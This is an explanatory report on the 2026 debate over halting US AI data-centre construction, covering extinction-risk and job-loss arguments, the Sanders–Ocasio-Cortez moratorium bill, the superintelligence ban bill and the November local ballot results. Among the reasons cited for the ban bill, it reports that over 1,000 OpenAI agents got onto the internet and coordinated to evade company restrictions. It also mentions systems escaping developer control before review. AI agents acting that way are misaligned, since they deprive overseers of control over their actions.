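# Extinction risk, job losses and the case for halting AI data-centre construction

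## What the dispute is about

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of networked computers. The largest new ones hold many thousands of the specialised chips that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. A growing number of people in the United States want to stop their construction. Many have local reasons, such as electricity bills or water. Others think advanced AI is likely enough to destroy humanity that nobody should build more data centres for it. Critics of this second view answer that the danger is negligible, or that people should talk instead about the harm AI does to jobs.

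The two positions only partly address the same question. The case for stopping construction combines a forecast with a policy. The reply offers a rival forecast and a view about what deserves public attention, and people who give it may support or oppose new data centres.

### The terms

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, define existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. These include extinction and permanent dystopia, which in arguments about AI usually means that people survive but lose control over their future for good. They trace catastrophic risks from AI to four sources: people who deliberately use it to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen; competition that pushes companies and armies to hand decisions to machines too early; accidents and leaks inside the organisations that build it; and "rogue" systems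 that pursue goals nobody intended. They include mass unemployment under competition.

P(doom) is half-joking shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The number means little unless the person specifies the outcome, the period and the conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has given AI a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping us out. That quotation appears, without a time period, in the findings of a federal bill to halt construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. A ten per cent chance within a decade is far more alarming than a ten per cent chance ever. Conditions matter just as much, since someone may give a low figure because they expect governments to intervene. That figure would then be a poor argument against intervention.

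Here, economic disruption means harm to workers from AI through layoffs, lower pay, forced changes of occupation or jobs that employers never create. This last harm is easy to miss because nobody is dismissed. Displacement is narrower and means that a worker loses a job or some tasks to automation, whether or not new work appears elsewhere. Predictions vary widely. At the high end, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and doubts that new jobs would make up for the loss. The economist Anton Korinek goes further and considers a future in which the economy no longer needs labour at all.

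Compute is the computing power that AI chips supply. Developers use it for training and inference. Training means building or improving a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference means running the finished model for users, who ask it questions or give it tasks. A new data centre may serve either purpose, and a company short of chips can often move some between the two.

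### Where the quarrel began

The argument took its present shape in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter raised jobs and survival together, not as rival causes, and asked whether to "automate away all the jobs" right before asking about nonhuman minds that might replace us. It called for oversight of large pools of compute but did not ask anyone to stop building data centres.

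Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, calling the letter's risks hypothetical and writing that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Their title refers to a 2021 paper that likened language models to parrots that stitch words together without understanding them. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted laws to force companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do.

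On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

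Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day with a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them "should immediately shut down their data centres". If they believed, as Lazar and his co-authors suspected, that the danger depended on some further scientific advance, then more urgent harms should come first. The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a distant danger may still need early work. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made that point in the press release, using the example of pandemics before COVID-19, and listed misinformation and malicious use as problems to tackle at the same time. Some people now accept the first half's conclusion, at least for data centres that companies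 have yet to build.

Other critics were blunter. Bender told Vice that the one-sentence statement looked like "a media stunt". In June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race to develop one, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* that such an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong.

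### Three ways to set the risk aside

Critics who say "forget extinction" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

One view is that the probability of extinction is negligible. The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" in September 2026, a remark that Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) quotes and disputes. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. This view is a factual claim that can be tested against evidence of what AI systems can do and how they behave without human direction. It does not settle what to do about data centres. According to Jacobin, some of the people on the left who dismiss talk of extinction still organise against construction because of water, energy and emissions.

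A different claim is that the risk is real but jobs deserve attention first. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but that it was crowding out problems already on their way, including the effect on jobs. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, likewise warned that people who blindly believe the predictions of death will miss economic and social upheaval. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was concerned with other neglected subjects, including data centres. So a person can object that extinction risk draws attention from other problems and still want more scrutiny of data-centre construction. The objection depends on a value judgement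 about how much a probable harm to workers now should count against a possible harm to everyone later. It also assumes that public concern for one takes concern from the other.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks it is a mistake to rank extinction risk against job losses. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, starts from the standard argument for extinction: developers will make AI that does everything better than people, turn it into agents that act on their own, and fail to give those agents the right goals. In her view, an AI that killed everyone would be an exotic way for that to end. In the more familiar way, people would lose their wages, then their investment income, then their political influence to AI that is better at getting all three, and unemployment is the easiest part of this to see. She grants that either disaster could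 come without the other, and that job losses alone would probably not lead to extinction.

Her argument covers AI with aims of its own. It applies less to a call-centre worker replaced by software that does exactly what its owner wants. That worker's problem is who gets the gains, and it would remain even if the extinction risk were zero. Job loss and extinction merge into a single harm only in the most extreme case.

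The remaining position is that the risk is serious but a construction halt is the wrong response. Even someone with a very high p(doom) can hold it. One reason to oppose a halt is that construction may move elsewhere. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* cites Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 over energy and land, while construction in the region carried on. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have between them committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The parallel with the United States is loose, since a city-state's demand can spill over to its neighbours far more easily than a continent's. Still, Singapore's pause had little visible effect on total construction.

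Others worry about the problems a halt would not solve. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think local opposition has legitimate grounds but fear that it hides a bigger problem, the wealth and political influence of the AI companies. (This is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator.) Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) says a moratorium works only if people use the time to collect data and get legislators, companies and residents working together.

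### Why buildings, and what stopping them would stop

Data centres give opponents of AI a physical target, which a model, being a computer file, does not. They take up land, draw power from a grid that other people depend on, and usually need permission from a local authority. *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, describes the new AI campuses as larger, more power-intensive and more visible than older corporate facilities. It advises the industry to treat public opposition as seriously as constraints on land and electricity. According to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*, developers cancelled a record number of proposed projects in the first quarter of 2026 after local resistance.

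Residents can influence data-centre construction through permits but have no similar power over the AI products themselves, so their power over permits is also in dispute. West Virginia's legislature cut back local zoning powers over data centres in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, while a similar bill failed in New Hampshire in May 2026. Developers have also sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina to overturn their zoning decisions.

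The dispute involves two policies with similar names. A construction halt is a legal stop on building or expanding AI data centres, while existing ones keep running. A development pause is a stop on making AI systems more capable, whether or not construction continues. The 2023 open letter asked for a development pause. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one of each. His moratorium bill of March 2026 is a construction halt. In September, his Senate office announced a separate bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has safety rules in place (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that this second bill would also permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's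 destruction. He thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

A halt to data-centre construction and a pause in AI development could each operate without the other. A company that had to stop building data centres could still train a more dangerous model on chips it already owns. If development were paused instead, the company could keep building data centres to sell today's models to more customers, who could keep replacing staff with them. A worker who fears losing their job and a researcher who fears human extinction might therefore sign the same petition against data centres but want different things from it.

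### A way to compare

One comparison has room for all of these concerns. A halt is worthwhile if

(fall in catastrophe probability × loss avoided) + economic harm avoided > benefits forgone + harm shifted elsewhere

or, in symbols,

ΔP × L + E > B + S

Here ΔP is P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the halt and P₁ the probability with it, over the same period. L is the size of the loss, which depends heavily on whether future generations are counted as well as people now alive. E is the harm to workers that the halt would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm AI does to them. B is what people give up because AI arrives later or costs more, such as medical treatments or construction workers' wages. S is the harm that the halt shifts elsewhere, such as pollution from a data centre that a company builds in a country with weaker rules. If the danger of catastrophe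 also moves abroad, that belongs in ΔP, because P₀ and P₁ cover a catastrophe wherever it starts. All the terms need a common unit, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how to convert them.

The case for a halt depends most on ΔP, the amount by which a halt would reduce the probability of extinction, rather than on p(doom), the probability itself. In an invented example, Ann puts the probability of extinction at 20 per cent and thinks a halt would leave it there, so for her the first term is zero, however large L is. Ben puts the probability at only 1 per cent but thinks a halt would reduce it to 0.9 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points amounts to eight million expected deaths avoided. Ben therefore has a stronger reason than Ann to support the halt, even though he thinks extinction is much less likely.

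P₀ sets a ceiling on ΔP, since a halt cannot remove more risk than there is. If P₀ is negligible, so is ΔP, and the case for a halt has to rest on E. But when the loss is this large, only a very small probability is negligible. A one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

A halt could raise the probability of catastrophe if it let less careful developers take the lead, or if companies saved up money and chips during the halt and then rushed ahead afterwards. It could lower the probability if it slowed the most dangerous work and researchers used the time to learn how to control these systems. A high p(doom) isn't evidence for either outcome.

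## The 2026 federal bill to halt data-centre construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The five-page bill would halt data-centre construction across the United States. The idea came from environmentalists. Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and one of its directors recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the proposal out of hand. Sanders then took it up and gave it a much larger purpose. At the launch he called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

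### Two fears in one bill

The bill opens with findings, which give the sponsors' reasons and create no legal duties. The first group has ten items, mostly quotations from business leaders, and six of the ten concern work. Elon Musk predicts that AI and robots "will replace all jobs". Bill Gates thinks people "won't be needed for most things" within a decade. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, while Jim Farley, head of Ford, expects it to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within ten years. The group also includes Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

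Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is the only figure given for the risk of extinction, though Musk expressed a similar concern when he spoke of "summoning the demon". The other items cover surveillance, the speed of the AI revolution, and a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

The list is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs. It contains forecasts and plans but no count of jobs already lost to AI. Some of the forecasters sell AI and gain when customers believe it can replace staff. The forecasters also disagree. Suleyman expects more automation in 18 months than Farley expects in a decade.

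A second group of findings quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause, but these quotations support a construction halt less well than the sponsors suggest. The people quoted all want slower, safer or better-coordinated AI development, but none of them asks anyone to stop building data centres. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also make their support conditional on other countries slowing down, so their statements are better evidence for an international agreement than for a halt by the United States alone.

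### Which sites the bill covers

The official text of the Senate bill defines an AI data centre as buildings and equipment that meet three conditions:

1. They stand on a single site, or on sites that adjoin or otherwise connect.
2. The same entity owns or operates them, or entities under common control do.
3. Either (A) they serve "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", or (B) they have a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts *and* a design or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, or that cools individual components with liquid.

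A rack is a cabinet of servers. AI chips use a lot of power in a small space and get very hot, so dense racks and liquid cooling are good clues that a building is meant for AI. Under test B, an official can identify a likely AI site from its electrical and cooling plans without knowing what software will run there.

Press summaries often omit part of the bill's two tests for which facilities it covers. Oladimeji (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, wrote that the bill applies to AI facilities of more than 20 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gave both tests but omitted the racks and the cooling from the second.

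| Invented site | Test A: AI at scale | Test B: over 20 MW, with dense racks or liquid cooling | Does the halt apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW, trains AI models | Yes | No, too small | Yes |
| 60 MW, hosts websites and company records, ordinary racks, air cooling | No | No, neither feature | No |
| 60 MW, runs weather forecasts, liquid cooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 MW, runs weather forecasts, liquid cooling | No | No, too small | No |

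Anyone relying on the 20-megawatt figure alone would wrongly exempt the 15-megawatt AI site and include the large ordinary data centre. The weather-forecasting centre is a more awkward case, because the halt would stop its construction even if it never ran an AI model.

The rule about connected sites stops a company from escaping test B by dividing a 60-megawatt campus into four neighbouring buildings of 15 megawatts each. But the bill does not define "at scale", so an agency or a court would have to decide whether the term covers, for example, a university's small cluster of AI chips.

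### What would stop and what would continue

If the bill became law, "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed" from that day. The word "proceed" extends the ban to half-finished sites, where builders would have to stop work.

The bill does not define "upgrading" either, and this may be its most important gap. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade. The halt would then come close to freezing the computing power of existing centres. Under a narrower reading, companies could keep adding computing power to their existing buildings.

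The bill does not pause AI development or limit what companies do in existing centres, including training. It could slow development only indirectly, by making compute scarce, and that might not work. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, nevertheless describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

The Secretary of Energy could enforce the bill by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, finances, wages and jobs. The report would be much more useful to a neighbour with a noise complaint than to an official looking for a dangerous training run, because those details don't include how many chips a centre holds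 or what models a company trains there.

### How the halt would end

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws with a long list of safeguards. Sorted by the harm they address, they are:

- **Danger from AI itself.** The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
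- **Harm to workers across the economy.** Policies must be in place to prevent job displacement due to AI, and the public must share in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- **Harm from the data centres.** Any centre that a company builds or upgrades after the halt must not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change. The communities it would affect must have the power to approve or reject it. It must receive no government subsidy, and it must create union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

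The union requirement could sit under workers instead, but it helps the electricians who build data centres, not the office staff whom AI replaces.

The safety condition leaves one extinction risk unaddressed. Federal reviewers would examine products before their release, but a developer can run a powerful system inside the company for months without releasing it, and the system could escape the developer's control before the reviewers see it.

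The condition on displacement is vague. A strict reading would require policies that stop AI from displacing any workers, which would probably mean banning many ordinary uses of software, while a retraining scheme might satisfy a looser reading.

The halt would end only if Congress met every condition. Even a strict and effective system of federal review would not end it if new data centres still received tax breaks. Someone who supports the bill only because of extinction risk would therefore have to wait for labour agreements too, and a trade unionist would have to wait for safety reviews. Combining the conditions lets a single bill serve both groups, but one group's unmet conditions could prolong the halt after the other group was ready to end it.

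The halt has no expiry date. Under the bill, it would last until Congress passed a law that contained all of these safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium. But no Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could lift the halt with a one-sentence law and adopt none of the safeguards. In practice, the list is a political demand. The clause still puts the burden on people who want to build, who would have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president.

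Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes the danger more mildly than the Senate sponsors did, referring to "long-term economic and social stability" rather than the future of humanity. She still speaks in it of "the existential harm AI poses to our society", which could mean a threat to either.

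### Would construction move abroad?

Critics immediately objected that companies would build elsewhere. An opinion piece of 6 April in The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that companies were already investing in India and in the Nordic countries, which have cool climates, cheap electricity and plenty of land. It argued that even a temporary moratorium would send these countries capital that would otherwise have stayed in America, along with about 1,500 construction jobs for each data centre.

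The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to stop exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American halt. Deseret News (2026) presents this clause as a response to the worry about foreign competitors. The ban covers networking and storage equipment as well as chips. It also applies to resale from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so a buyer in Oslo could not legally pass the hardware on to a neighbour's AI data centre.

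Under the bill, an American company that gave up on a site in Ohio could still build a data centre in Norway, but it could not fill it with American chips unless Norway had comparable laws on product review, job displacement, local consent and other matters. The United States does not have such laws itself, and it is hard to think of a country that does. For companies that depend on American chips, the restriction is a good answer to the objection that they would build abroad instead.

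The bill would make new data centres illegal in the United States and put almost every foreign one off limits to American AI chips, leaving those chips with few legal buyers. Existing American centres could perhaps take some as replacements, if replacing a chip does not count as upgrading. Together, the two clauses would restrict the supply of compute far more than a construction halt alone.

The clause also has weaknesses. *Section by Section* (2026) in effect describes a ban on hardware "of US origin", which leaves other countries free to use their own chips. China already makes some, and every government cut off from American supplies would have a reason to invest in alternatives, so the export ban would become less effective the longer the halt lasted. It would also be hard to enforce, because it depends on how a foreign buyer uses the hardware after it arrives.

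Those limits bear on a separate objection, that China would pull ahead. On the day of the launch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy", saying it would let China move quicker. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that it would amount to a "surrender flag", Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Sanders replied that the Chinese are also worried about AI and that the two governments should negotiate joint limits, according to The Washington Times (1 April 2026). That may be sensible, but the bill does not make the halt depend on such a deal, so the United States would stop first and negotiate afterwards.

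Other critics doubt that a halt is the right response to any of the harms in the findings. Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, a statement from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued that addressing fears about survival, household bills and jobs in good faith does not lead to a construction halt. The libertarian Cato Institute called a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that might leave the underlying problems unsolved. The sponsors' best reply is that the conditions for lifting the halt address those problems directly. Companies that want to build again would have a strong reason to lobby for the safeguards, although they would have an equally strong reason to lobby for repeal.

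### The bill that targets AI itself

Six months after the moratorium bill, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets development directly. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention jobs, electricity bills or construction. When they announced the bill on 3 September, they cited recent cases in which companies had lost control of their systems. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. Sanders's Senate office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

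The permanent ban on "superintelligence" would also prohibit AI that only equals humans, because the sponsors' definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. People usually reserve the term for AI well beyond human ability. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

A temporary pause would apply to less capable but still advanced systems, defined by the amount of calculation that goes into training them. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach it in

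10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds,

or just under twelve days. The largest existing data centres could manage that easily. Under the moratorium bill such a training run would remain legal, whereas the superintelligence bill would stop it wherever in the United States it took place.

The pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its full staff and issued clear rules. After that, according to Stan, no company could develop or sell advanced AI without a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would also monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, including the period before release, where the moratorium bill leaves a gap. Individuals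 who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

For someone concerned only about extinction, this bill is much better targeted than the other. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who supported the bill because he thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill offers little to workers worried about today's AI models or to families now paying more for electricity.

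Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would commit the United States to seeking such agreements and using tools such as export controls, but it would not delay the domestic pause until agreements were reached. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

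### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate referred the moratorium bill, S. 4214, to its commerce committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The House version, H.R. 9442, started with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. On 1 July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee was about to vote on legislation about data centres and energy, with no moratorium under consideration. The superintelligence bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September.

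The moratorium's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. After his party's losses, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged colleagues to act on data centres before they lost their majority, and his plans included a moratorium. His earlier legislation dealt with household electricity costs. An economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) warned against counting everyone who wants AI companies to cover their own costs as a vote for a national halt.

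On 17 November, current and incoming House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol at an event hosted by Food & Water Watch to call for the bill's passage. The speakers included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls how bills reach the House floor, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water. Her concerns were much closer to Food & Water Watch's original campaign than to Sanders's warning about the human race.

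Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The new Democratic majorities could give the bills the hearings and votes they did not get in 2026. But Donald Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto either one, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

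## The November 2026 votes on data centres

While the moratorium bill was in committee, many towns and counties held their own votes on data centres, though no state held a statewide one. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and 40 of the results went against the industry. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, calls it the largest wave of such votes on record.

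### What the counts include

The figure of 40 out of 41 comes from Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centres.

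Some commentators give a larger figure. Huq (2026), in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, writes that data centres lost 46 out of 47 local referendums in some thirteen states in a single week. But six of those losses came earlier in the year, and Arkansas, one of the thirteen states, had no measures due until December.

Both counts probably miss some votes. Ballotpedia lists four measures in Maine on 3 November, but The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reports that at least eight towns there approved bans that day.

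The 40 results also differ a good deal in what they do. Grouped by effect, Bonatesta's list looks like this:

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres, or on most or large ones | 17 |
| Six-month pause | 3 |
| Refusal of land or terms for a particular site or project | 6 |
| New requirement, such as voter approval, zoning or a financial guarantee | 5 |
| Advisory vote with no legal force | 9 |

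So half of the 40 results banned or paused construction. Four of the six refusals concerned a single proposal in Wilmington, Ohio.

The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country either. Of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had identified by September, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition. Most of these votes therefore took place where opponents were already organised enough to collect signatures, while towns that would welcome a data centre had little reason to hold a referendum.

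### What the measures stop

Eight Ohio cities and villages amended their charters, the local equivalent of a constitution, to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. The bans last until voters amend the charters again. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) reports that all eight passed with at least 60 per cent of the vote.

The closest result was in Oregon, a city near Toledo, where 60.7 per cent voted in favour. The vote also had the clearest effect. Two days later the developer Vantage Data Centers said its project in the city would "not move forward as proposed".

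The effect in Trenton is harder to establish. The ban blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). But Amazon's 18-building site is outside the city limits, where the ban doesn't apply, so the vote may not stop the project. Local news outlets disagree about whether the ban applies to another data centre already under construction inside the city. The effect in Piqua is also unclear, because the city had signed agreements for a Meta project before its residents voted.

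Wiscasset, Maine, voted 1,363 to 712 for a six-month pause on AI data centres, according to Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026). The town had no rules for such centres, and a supporter's letter, Wiscasset Newspaper's *Vote yes for Wiscasset moratorium*, asked for time to write some. The writer disliked the centres' noise, pollution and effect on energy prices, but thought that some might one day suit small Maine towns.

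The measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a public vote before the city can sell, lease or approve development of one large industrial site if the project costs more than $450 million. Before the election, Ballotpedia (2026) noted that a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus there with 11 buildings and 800 megawatts of capacity. The measure does not ban data centres, so residents could still approve the campus.

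The Ohio bans set their limit by electrical power, whatever the computers are for. They would stop a 60-megawatt centre for company records but allow a 15-megawatt centre for training AI models. The federal moratorium bill would stop the smaller centre. A power limit makes sense for protecting the grid and the neighbourhood, but it is poorly suited to stopping dangerous AI.

### The governors who backed a halt

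In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Governor Greg Abbott in a state that Republicans had held for 32 years. She had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Abbott had once called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that by August he too wanted to restrict data centres in rural areas and remove their tax incentives. Both candidates therefore promised limits, but only Hinojosa wanted a halt.

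The campaign in Texas was largely about money. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, wanted to end data centres' sales-tax exemption, which one research group expects to cost the state up to $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same politicians closing their schools and giving billions to data centres.

New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, took up the call for a moratorium and won re-election, even as her party lost both chambers of the state legislature. Her result is more informative than Hinojosa's, because Hinojosa ran in a very good year for Democrats, who gained at least 262 state legislative seats nationwide. Supporting a moratorium may have helped Ayotte, but sitting governors often do better than their party for other reasons.

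Not every Republican who supported a moratorium won. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, came out for a one-year moratorium in August. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township, so that race was a poor test of the issue. Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, who had both called for a pause, won the governorships of Georgia and Maine. Ruddock welcomed the results but cautioned that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

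### Did people vote against data centres or against AI?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit that warns about AI, thinks most commentators misread the election. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), he argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself and that Congress should provide one. He says national polls show that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and that most, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts.

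Those polls are much better evidence of what people want than of why they voted as they did on 3 November. Someone can tell a pollster that AI companies should pause and then vote against a local data centre because of the electricity bill.

The best-known polls don't show why people oppose data centres either. Gallup found in March that 71 per cent of Americans opposed construction in their area. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that the same percentage of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). These figures make it less likely that the ballot results merely reflect which towns held votes. But a person who fears for the water supply and a person who fears extinction would give the same answer to either question. To separate them, a poll would have to ask opponents to choose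 their main reason from electricity bills, water, land, jobs and extinction.

In Marquette's polling of Wisconsin voters, the share who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55 per cent in October 2025 to 69 per cent in March 2026 and then 76 per cent, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. Yet only 10 per cent named data centres among their top two issues. Opposition that is broad but seldom a priority can easily win a referendum solely on data centres and still have little effect on a race for governor.

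Campaigners' messages to voters provide more direct evidence, and most of them concern local effects. Monterey Park, California, which held one of the six earlier votes, permanently banned data centres in June with 88 per cent support. The measure was meant to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Before the midterms, Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, found concern in both parties about electricity rates, water and job creation, meaning the work that a data centre brings to an area, which is a separate worry from AI replacing people. Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited annual electricity rate increases of more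 than 25 per cent in some regions and polls in which a plurality of voters saw data centres as a threat to their energy costs.

Granville's result fits Krueger's reading better. It had the widest margin among the eight Ohio bans, with 82 per cent voting yes, although nobody had proposed a data centre there. The organisers called their measure largely symbolic. If people objected only to harms they expected to suffer themselves, residents of a village with no project should have cared less than those of Oregon, which had one. But there are other explanations. A real project brings a developer, promised jobs and tax revenue, which can win votes against a ban, and Granville's residents could see what was happening to their neighbours.

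A position between the two seems more plausible than either. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the land-use disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. On that view, people object to AI as well as to the buildings, mainly because of what it might do to their work and less because of extinction risk. Local costs remain the best-supported explanation for the ballot results, and distrust of AI probably widened the margins.

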